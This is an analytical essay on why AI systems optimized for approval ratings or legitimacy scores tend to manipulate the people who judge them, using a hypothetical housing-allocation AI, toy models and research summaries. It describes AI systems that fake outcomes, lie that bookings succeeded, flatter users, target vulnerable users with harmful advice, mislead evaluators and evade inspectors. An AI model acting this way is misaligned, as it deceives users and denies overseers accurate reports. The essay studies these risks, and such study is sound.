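In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission considered repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing down or blocking websites. US agencies have to consider public comments when they make rules, and this proposal attracted more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

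Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the broadband industry funded a campaign that paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality, or about 50 cents per comment. The campaign hired companies that collect people's details for marketers, and these companies used the names of real people who had never agreed to comment. There were also fake comments against the repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them.

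The contractors also had to fake people's permission to use their names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes an advertising company that fabricated "all or nearly all of the records of consent" in at least three other campaigns. Anyone who checked its paperwork would have found false evidence that each supporter had agreed.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although the people running their campaign ignored warning signs. The companies paid for a large number of comments, and contractors found a cheap way to supply them. A developer who trains a system on a legitimacy score could likewise get fraud without asking for it.

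Schneier on Security (2021) attributed the discovery to the crudeness of the fakes and warned that AI could produce huge numbers of convincing comments. Language models can now easily write a different comment for every invented resident. A better check is to contact a random sample of the supposed authors, because the person named on a fake comment will not remember sending it, however well written it is.

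### Three tests on hard cases

When a real person sincerely accepts a system's authority, one can ask, as with the civics class, whether they would still accept it if they learned how they came to do so. One can also ask whether they would still accept it if they were better informed about the system, and whether, on reflection, they would endorse the way they came to accept it.

Susser and colleagues' account supports all three tests. Targets typically feel manipulated when they discover the method, and deceived people would often choose differently if they had the facts. Susser and colleagues also quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who describes manipulation as disrupting ways of choosing that people would "critically endorse". Carroll and colleagues' proposal to ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened resembles the third test.

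| How people came to accept | Survives disclosure of the method | Survives better information | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The southern letters | No | No | No |
| An honest campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A true but one-sided briefing | If readers knew it was advocacy | Often not | If they could also hear the other side |
| Adapting to having no alternative | Often | Often | Often |

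Imagine that the northern version publishes the results of its 400 appeals, including the 310 that failed, along with a moving interview with a mother whose appeal succeeded. It openly states that it is doing this to build trust. Residents could learn everything about this campaign without changing their minds, so it passes even though it appeals to emotion and raises the score. However, the system might have published nothing if only five appeals had succeeded, so residents who realize this should be suspicious when it publishes no results.

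The one-sided briefing in the southern version truthfully reports that every refused applicant receives a personal letter and that all 400 appeals got a reply within weeks, but it leaves out that nobody could change a decision. Most residents would probably withdraw their approval if they learned this. A one-sided account can be acceptable when someone else presents the other side. A jury can reach a sound verdict even though the defence lawyer argues only one side, because the prosecutor argues the other. The southern briefing fails because the system is the only source of information about its appeals.

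But the test of better information has a weakness, because someone has to choose the information. If a hostile newspaper reported one true story about a family that cheated to get a subsidy, approval might collapse, but that would not prove the earlier approval was mistaken. A fair version of the test would give people whatever the system's supporters and its critics considered important, and time to think about it.

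Adaptation is the hardest case. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an *adaptive preference*, a desire that adjusts to what is possible without the person noticing. Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if they have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

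Suppose the housing system has refused a man five times, and he has nowhere else to apply. He gradually stops hoping for a flat of his own and sincerely tells pollsters that the system has the right to decide. Nobody used a method on him that an auditor could disclose, and he knows the facts. If a researcher asks him to reflect, he may say he has accepted the situation and is happier for it. His acceptance can pass all three tests, but it is poor evidence that the system deserves its authority.

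He lacks the fourth condition of valid consent, a real option to refuse. A more revealing test would be to let him take his case to a human panel and see whether he still preferred the system. Elster did not think every such adjustment was a mistake, because people can also choose to want less, as the Stoics recommended. An observer may be unable to tell whether someone adjusted deliberately.

His acceptance is not manufactured if the city can't afford an alternative. But if the system learned that residents with nowhere else to go give more favorable answers, and used its control over procedures to close the other routes to housing aid, his acceptance would be manufactured even if the system misled no one.

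### When endorsement becomes the target

A developer might use the third test to train the system, rewarding it whenever people, on reflection, endorsed how they had formed their opinions. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains why this would probably go wrong.

Demski begins with a precise idea of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. For the chance of rain, one could write this as

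P_Alice(rain | P_Bob(rain) = p) = p.

If Alice learns that Bob puts the chance of an event at 70 percent, she does too. People have good reasons to endorse some beliefs and not others. They look for signs of good reasoning, such as valid logic, reliable evidence and the absence of an agenda. They also know that some states of mind are unreliable, including their own when they are drunk or exhausted.

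These signs are only rules of thumb, and a system that searched for whatever people would endorse most strongly could find the cases where the rules fail. Demski expects it to exploit "some illegitimate corner-case in our endorsement heuristics". For example, one sign on Demski's list is that many people have had a chance to object and have not. A housing system could satisfy that rule by making the objection form so tedious that nobody finished it.

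Demski uses "legitimacy" for the ideal that people are trying to recognize when they endorse something. This covers good reasoning in general, so it is much broader than the right to exercise power. Endorsement is a proxy for this ideal, valuable only because of the process that normally produces it. A system that respects the process will sometimes have to accept less endorsement, for instance when it tells residents a fact that makes them doubt it.

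The difference is clearest for an AI that treats all future human feedback as correct and acts now on what it expects people to conclude later. Such an AI sounds obedient because it would shut down on Tuesday if it expected people to say on Wednesday that it should have. But if it can manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it will treat their future approval as a reason to go ahead. Demski proposes that the AI trust future feedback selectively, giving no weight to feedback it would obtain by manipulating people or seizing control of the feedback process. Williams's critical theory principle discounts a government's manufactured support on similar grounds.

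This requires the AI to recognize manipulation, and Demski doubts that any simple definition will be enough. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists dozens of features that can make reasoning trustworthy and warns that a system which avoided many forms of manipulation but missed a few could still be catastrophic. One reader objects that people have conflicting ideas about good reasoning, so they may not agree on what the AI should learn.

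The housing city would face the problem as soon as it asked residents in its quarterly survey whether they were happy with how they had formed their opinion. Most southern residents would say yes, because they believe the letters told them the truth. If the engineers then rewarded the system for those answers, it would have a further reason to keep the residents from finding out otherwise.

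## Why optimization rewards changing what people think

The engineers in the hypothetical city asked for a higher legitimacy score, not for misleading letters. Whether that request favours the letters depends on the argument's second and third premises. The second is that the system receives the same reward for real change as for perception management. The third is that perception management often takes fewer resources. One can examine these premises by drawing a causal diagram and assigning invented numbers to the resources each approach takes.

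### Two paths to the same score

In a *causal diagram*, arrows run from causes to effects. The housing system can raise its score along two paths:

action → real change → belief → score

action → belief → score

The northern version's working appeals affected the score through the longer path, and the southern version's letters affected it through the shorter one. A system that reworded the survey question would use a third path, directly from action to score.

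The diagram also includes legitimacy. On theories where better decisions help create a right to decide, an arrow runs from real change to legitimacy. But no arrow runs from legitimacy to the score, because residents can only report what they believe. The reward therefore stays the same if legitimacy changes but beliefs do not.

The two paths meet at belief, so a yes from a northern resident counts as much as a yes from a southern one, and the second premise holds whenever the score is the whole reward. It would fail if the developers also rewarded something they could measure before the paths meet, such as the number of successful appeals. But a system could raise that number by wrongly refusing people and then reversing those decisions.

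### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find incentives in diagrams like this one. Its example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests. But posts can also change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

A *control incentive* exists when a system scores higher by influencing a given variable. In simplified form, there is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal way of behaving and some alternative action d,

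E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the reward, E is its expected value, and U_{X_d} is the reward the system would get if only X changed, taking the value it would have had under action d. Let X be residents' beliefs, and let d be sending a one-line refusal. If the southern version sent its warm letters but residents held the beliefs that a one-line refusal would have given them, the score would probably fall back towards 52 percent. Beliefs affect the reward, so there is a control incentive on them.

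Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. In the housing diagram, such chains run through real change and through belief, but not through legitimacy. The system can therefore have an incentive to influence procedures and opinions, but not legitimacy itself.

A control incentive on belief is not a sign of manipulation. The northern version also scores higher because residents' beliefs change, but it changes them by improving what those beliefs are about. A system with the incentive also might not act on it. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little data or training, too little capacity, and a training process that settles on a mediocre strategy. The housing score is hard to learn from because it arrives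 only four times a year and covers thousands of decisions and letters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the more general point that trained systems do not fully satisfy even the objective their developers trained them on, whereas a control incentive is defined in terms of optimal behaviour.

The diagram also doesn't show how strong each incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An incentive's strength depends on the resources needed to act on it, which the third premise addresses.

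### A toy model

All the numbers in this model are invented. Let q be the amount of real change and m the amount of perception management. Each unit of either adds one point to the score. The effort required, measured in the same points, is 2q² for real change and m²/2 for perception management. Squaring the amounts makes the first improvements easy and later ones harder, as when a city corrects a confusing form before it hires more case officers. For equal amounts, real change takes four times as much effort.

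The system chooses q and m to maximize

q + m − 2q² − m²/2.

The AI keeps adding real change until a little more would lose as much as it gains, which happens when 4q = 1, so q = 0.25. The same reasoning gives m = 1 for perception management. The score rises by 1.25 points, 80 percent of which comes from perception management.

Now suppose each unit of real change raises legitimacy by 1 and each unit of perception management lowers it by 0.5, perhaps because deceived residents can no longer hold the system to account. Legitimacy then changes by 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Nobody can measure legitimacy in points, so the negative number means only that the system has a weaker claim to decide than it had at the start.

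If perception management requires half the resources, or m²/4, the system doubles it to m = 2. The score rises by 2.25, but legitimacy falls by 0.75. An engineer who saw only the scores would think the more efficient technique had made the system 80 percent more successful.

If an inspector sometimes catches the system, and the expected penalty is p points per unit of perception management, the best amount at the original cost is m = 1 − p. This falls to zero when p reaches 1, because each unit then loses as much in expected penalties as it adds to the score.

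| Invented case | Real change | Perception management | Rise in score | Change in legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Perception management at half the cost | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Original costs, expected penalty of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Original costs, expected penalty of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Real change as cheap as perception management | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |

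The penalty of 1 improves legitimacy by half a point compared with the original case, but it cuts the gain in the score from 1.25 to 0.25. A council that judged its inspectors by the score would conclude they were doing harm.

In the table, real change does not fall when letters take fewer points, because the system can put as many points as it likes into both letters and real change. If it were limited to the 0.625 points it uses in the original case, halving the points needed for a given amount of perception management would lower real change from 0.25 to about 0.19.

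### If honesty is cheaper

Being fair is often the easiest way to seem fair. In the model, real change contributes more to the score than perception management whenever it takes less effort per unit. Legitimacy still rises if real change takes more effort, as long as it takes less than twice as much. At exactly twice the effort, q is 0.5, m is 1, and the gain and the loss cancel out.

But a system will still manage perceptions when honesty is easy. In the last row of the table, m is still 1 because the letters add more to the score than they cost. A system that can be honest and manage perceptions will do both, unless they compete for the same budget or one interferes with the other.

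The relative costs will vary from case to case. In the experiment on students' work goals, sham voice produced 57 percent of the gain in fairness ratings that real voice did. If residents responded the same way, a useless appeal would raise ratings more per dollar than a real one whenever it cost less than 57 percent as much, and a queue that nobody reads costs far less than that. The model also assumes that each unit of real change adds a full point to the score, which is a generous assumption. In the trial of the 40-hour police course, officers' conduct improved but residents' general ratings of the police hardly changed.

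There is a broader reason to expect that changing what people think will be easier than improving the decisions. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a reader quotes an older argument by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about AI systems that developers judge by sensor readings. He argued that such a system can produce good readings either by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and that the second will often be much easier because it has far fewer constraints. A survey is a sensor in this sense. To improve the housing decisions, the system has to respect the budget, the number of flats and the facts of each case, while a letter only has to be believable.

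People's opinions of such a system may also be easy to change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form their preferences when asked for them, and that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original ones were weak or uncertain. Most residents in the polling sample have never applied for housing aid, so few of them are likely to have firm views about who should allocate it.

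AI could make real change cheaper too. A language model can reread a refused application for pennies, so honest appeals would cost much less than they do with case officers. But each successful applicant would still need a subsidy. The third premise is therefore most plausible where real change uses up something scarce, such as money or housing, and least plausible where the problem is a badly designed form or an unexplained rule.

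### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the version of *Goodhart's law* that is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms behind it.

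*Regressional* Goodhart, the mildest form, requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better players on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Ordinary housing offices that write considerate letters may also make decisions more carefully, but a considerate letter is little evidence of careful decisions when the office has tested ten thousand letters to find the one residents like best.

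In *causal* Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers might be both longer and better. A reward model could then learn to favour length, and training would produce longer answers that are no better. The southern letters are a similar case, because good procedures usually lead to good opinions, but improving opinions directly doesn't improve procedures. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the system actively manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper describes its models as too weak for that and warns that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

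Goodhart's law does not mean that every measure is worthless as a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher values of the measure. The answer depends largely on how often extreme values occur. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising. For very high values of the measure, it is approximately

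(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × the measure,

where a is the variance of the goal (how widely it varies), b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. If a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, about three quarters of a very high score reflects the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero among the highest scores.

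If the goal varies less than the discrepancy, it can fall as the score rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same fraction is −0.25. This could happen in the housing system if the quality of decisions varied little, the persuasiveness of letters varied a lot, and persuasive letters tended to accompany bad procedures. Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a discrepancy that takes extreme values much more often than a bell curve allows and is largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

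Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that people usually cannot observe either the goal or the discrepancy, so nobody knows which case describes a real legitimacy score. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effects of Goodhart's law depend on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so a city that optimizes gently might improve both its score and its legitimacy.

We can use the toy model to test when milder optimization would help. Let w be the weight the system gives to each point of the score relative to costs. In the original case w is 1, and a smaller w means milder optimization. The system's best choices are q = w/4 and m = w, so legitimacy changes by w/4 − w/2 = −w/4. In this version, milder optimization does less damage, but it never helps.

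That result depends on the assumption that the first bit of perception management does as much harm as the last. A friendly and truthful letter hardly does any harm, while an invented appeals process does a lot. If the harm is 0.5m² instead of 0.5m, legitimacy changes by

w/4 − w²/2.

Now legitimacy rises at first, peaks when w is 0.25, returns to its starting level when w is 0.5 and is 0.25 below that level when w is 1. The score climbs steadily throughout. Lambert describes this pattern of over-optimization in language models. The defence of mild optimization therefore holds for w below 0.5, if small amounts of perception management are nearly harmless. The city could not find that limit by watching the score, because the score keeps climbing steadily after legitimacy begins to fall.

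### Judges whose minds the system can change

Goodhart's law applies to exam results and railway contracts as well as surveys. With a legitimacy score, the AI can also change the people who give the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that a person has fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues instead let each evaluation depend on the person's state of mind at the time, including beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can alter.

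In the simplest example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of the same at +100. Over three steps, the AI collects −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, and every further step adds 100. For any period longer than two steps, the policy that maximizes Bob's ratings is to keep exposing him, although the original Bob would have wanted the AI never to start.

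In symbols, let a_t be the AI's action at step t, and let R_θ(a) be the rating that someone in state of mind θ would give to action a. Bob's ratings add up to

R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + … + R_θH(a_H),

where H is the last step and θ can be different at each one. Another possibility is to ask people at the end for their opinion of everything that has happened, which replaces every θ in the sum with θH, the final state of mind. This may sound wiser, since people often understand events better in hindsight. But Carroll and colleagues find that it gives the AI even more freedom, because the objections people had earlier no longer count at all. An AI judged this way would do best to influence Bob even if it had only a single step.

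The quarterly survey in the housing city is closer to this final judgement. Residents assess three months of decisions using opinions that the system shaped during that time. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback is similar in structure, since people compare answers after reading them. Without special precautions, training may lead a model to win those comparisons by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

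Always serving people's original preferences instead would create a different problem, because the system would resist later changes of mind, including good ones. The story of Bob also doesn't establish which of his opinions should count. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a resident who starts out suspicious of all appeals might come to trust an honest one. The mathematics identifies an incentive to change people's minds, but deciding whether the change is acceptable requires a separate standard, such as the tests of valid consent.

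### Trial and error, or planning

Christiano describes two ways to get someone to vote for a candidate. One is to try many methods of persuasion and see which work. The other is to build a good model of how the voter behaves and use it to find actions that will lead them to vote that way. An AI system could come to manage perceptions in either way.

The southern version learned by trial and error, and it never needed to represent the survey or the people answering it. The most direct evidence of this process comes from experiments in which developers trained models on people's approval. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) mentions a system that people trained with feedback to grasp an object. The system learned to hold its hand so that it only looked to them as if it was grasping.

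A system that plans can find methods it has never tried. It might predict that residents who visit a certain advice centre give lower ratings, and recommend closing the centre on the grounds that this would save money. Records from earlier quarters would contain no warning of this. Carlsmith points out that advanced AI is useful in large part because it can find solutions humans would not think of, and that this ability also makes it hard to anticipate how a system will satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal.

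A system may also plan for something other than what its developers rewarded. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about sex and status and use birth control. Training on the legitimacy score might similarly produce a system that tries to get grateful replies from applicants. It would score well as long as grateful applicants also gave favorable survey answers. If the engineers then replaced the survey with a better measure, the system might keep seeking gratitude until further training changed its aim.

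Christiano adds a more worrying possibility, that a system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, since a high score helps it keep its position. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such a system. Many different goals could lead to seeking influence, which makes it more likely, but developers build systems up gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from doing anything else. The argument about manufactured consent doesn't depend on how often training produces such systems, because trial and error is enough to produce the southern letters.

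### Longer horizons and repeated retraining

How far ahead a system optimizes affects both routes. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that optimizes over a single conversation cannot change a city's ideas about appeals, but one that optimizes over years might. A longer horizon also gives the influence time to raise the score. For example, a campaign against appeals might lower the score by two points in its first quarter, because it irritates residents, and raise it by half a point in every quarter after that. A system that counts only the next four quarters would reject the campaign, but one that counts six would favor it, because the total is then −2 + 5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

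Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who can change permanently from one state of mind to another. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average the AI can get without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change, because any initial loss of reward, however large, becomes small compared with the total.

Shortening the horizon is only a partial solution. Misleading headlines get clicks today and make people distrust a website later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose them, but one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon also works against real change whenever the benefits take time to appear. If residents noticed only half of the northern improvements before the next survey,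 real change in the toy model would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Many buyers will want long horizons anyway because, as Carlsmith observes, people and institutions have long-term aims they would like to automate.

Retraining can give a system a long horizon even when each version has a short one. Each quarter starts with residents whose opinions earlier versions have already shaped, and with a system that has kept whatever worked. Suppose this experience makes perception management 10 percent cheaper every quarter, while the cost of case officers and subsidies stays the same. After seven quarters, perception management costs less than half of what it did at the start, and the toy model has moved from the first row of the table past the second.

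New surveys will not necessarily correct the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, asking him again about his preferences will only confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories. Asking can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates. A resident with no opinion about the housing system may form one because a pollster asks every quarter, and the most recent letter will probably come to mind.

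### What exposure costs

A company or government that deceives people risks a scandal, and an AI system that causes one may be removed from its role. In the toy model, this risk deters perception management completely when the expected penalty is at least 1, and partly when it is lower. At the original costs, a penalty above 0.5 makes legitimacy rise. At half the original cost of perception management, the penalty must exceed 0.75 to do so, though a penalty of 1 still eliminates perception management.

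But the expected penalty is the size of the fine times the chance of getting caught. A fine of 4 points per unit with a 25 percent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1 point per unit. If the system learns to write letters that inspectors catch only 10 percent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.4. The best amount of perception management then rises from 0 to 0.6, and legitimacy drops slightly below where it started.

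One commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that systems would learn to hide in this way, and imagined a system that tries to lower the crime rate by making crime report forms longer. The commenter argued that people would soon notice, and that developers would have to correct the system many times before it found a trick nobody spotted. By then they would understand the problem well. Christiano partly agreed, saying that most ways of corrupting sensors go through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognize and penalize, but expected this protection to fail eventually, though quite late.

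The essay itself is less optimistic about problems that give no clear warning. Christiano expects people to fix bad proxies for a while, until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. In one example, which is close to the housing case, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and end up hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. The public may then never agree that anything has gone wrong, because complaints and reported feelings are the evidence people would normally rely on.

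The penalty also has to reach the system while it is learning. Suppose a newspaper reveals after two years that nobody in the south could change a decision. The mayor might lose an election over the scandal, and the score might fall to 30 percent. But by then the engineers have rewarded the letters in eight quarterly rounds of training, with no penalty in any of them.

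## What happened when AI systems were trained on approval

The housing system is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real AI systems to win votes, endorsements and good ratings. Some won approval by doing better work, while others learned to flatter or mislead the people who judged them. The outcome seems to depend largely on what the system could do to win approval and how much its judges could see.

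### A rule that won votes

The most encouraging result comes from *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). This study from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used reinforcement learning to design a rule for sharing money, with votes as the reward. Groups of four people played an online investment game for real payment. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a "referee" then divided it among them.

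After playing ten rounds under each of two referees, the players voted for the one they wanted to run the final few rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

It is hard to find a good rule for this game. If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so it pays to keep everything and live off the others. A referee who returns 1.6 coins for every coin contributed removes that temptation but leaves the poorer players far behind. Another option is to reward people for the fraction of their money they contribute. If C is the total contribution and ρᵢ is the fraction that player i contributed, that player receives

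1.6 × C × ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄).

For example, suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund is then 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins. The table shows each rule's payouts in this example. It also shows the share of real players, across all levels of inequality, who voted for the AI's rule over each alternative.

| Rival rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives | Votes for the AI's rule |
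|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Training the AI on live games would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI adjusted its rule to win these simulated players' votes, and new groups of people then tested the result. The AI's rule resembled the one in the last row, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore compensated poorer players for their bad start without rewarding freeloading. Where inequality was greatest, players had no clear preference between the two rules. The AI's rule also won 63 percent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

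This was real change, and the design left the AI little opportunity for anything else. It could act only through payouts, so it could not persuade players with words. Players could also see what everyone had contributed and received. Because the rule had no memory and based payouts only on the players' contributions, the AI could not save larger payouts for the last round before the vote.

Koster and colleagues trained another version of the rule on idealized players who cared only about their own earnings. It learned to favour the majority, paying out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. Overall, 57 percent preferred the original rule. Voters could punish the favouritism because it affected their own earnings within a few rounds, whereas most of the residents in the housing survey would never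 feel the effects of a useless appeal.

### Statements that a group can endorse

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at DeepMind, described a system that works entirely in words. They called it the Habermas machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his work on public deliberation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft with the broadest predicted support, collects criticisms and writes a revised version.

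Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, which counts against the suspicion that they preferred them because they were vague.

Participants know their own opinions, so they can tell if a statement misrepresents them, an advantage that a resident reading a letter about appeals doesn't have. But the design doesn't check facts, so a group could unite around a shared mistake. It is also hard to know why the members moved closer together. They may have learned from one another's arguments, or the machine may have found wording that made their disagreements less noticeable. A search for the most widely endorsed statement would reward both. If the city used such a statement to justify its housing policy, residents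 would have endorsed a summary of their opinions without necessarily accepting the system's right to act on it.

### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave a chatbot much more freedom. They started with a version of Llama 3, a small model by today's standards, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each batch. The experiment had four settings.

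| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking went through | To lie about the booking, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying a cigarette | A conversation after which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
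| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking setting is most like the southern letters, because users couldn't see whether the chatbot had done what it said. They would have disapproved of an error message, but they approved of a false confirmation immediately, before finding out that they had no ticket.

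Most people with a drug problem would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when these users were just 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging everybody would have lost far more approval than it gained, so the chatbot could raise its reward only by telling the two groups apart. It identified the vulnerable users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned these traits.

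Behaviour like this is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations will see two with vulnerable users on average, and about 13 percent of the time will see none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The chatbot trained with this mix of users also scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

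Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix in examples of safe behaviour throughout training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The other was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather, and the second model was less likely to recognize this behaviour as harmful.

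Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also of limited use. Williams and colleagues had it write private notes before replying to vulnerable users, and in nearly all of these notes it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The notes may not reflect how the chatbot reached its replies, so they cannot show whether it intended to manipulate anyone.

Mathematical work on people who can be influenced suggests that AI systems should have more incentive to manipulate them when optimizing over longer horizons. But Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they experimented with conversations of up to ten steps, compared with one or two. They think their training method was too unstable over longer conversations for the systems to learn to manipulate people more. That explanation is plausible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

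The simulated users behaved as their prompts told them to, so they can show how training responds to a certain pattern of feedback, but not how many people would give such feedback. The 2 percent figure is therefore an assumption, and Williams and colleagues describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The simulated users also could not grow suspicious over several months, discuss their experiences with a neighbour or call a newspaper. Still, the targeting result needs only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice, and such a minority very likely exists.

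### When the judges cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models against automatic stand-ins for human judgement, then had people judge the results. The models were trained to answer questions about a long story, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The researchers knew which answers were correct and paid the judges more for accurate judgements.

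The experiments on the story questions used two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about similar stories and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
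| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on small tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 percent of the official tests, compared with 58 percent for a program by the untrained model. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

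But the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it gave the model in training only the first few hundred words of each story. In about 87 percent of cases, the excerpt did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model that graded the answers did not see the story at all. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer and the grader couldn't recognize one, so there was little to learn except how to sound convincing. Some of the programming problems were also cut short.

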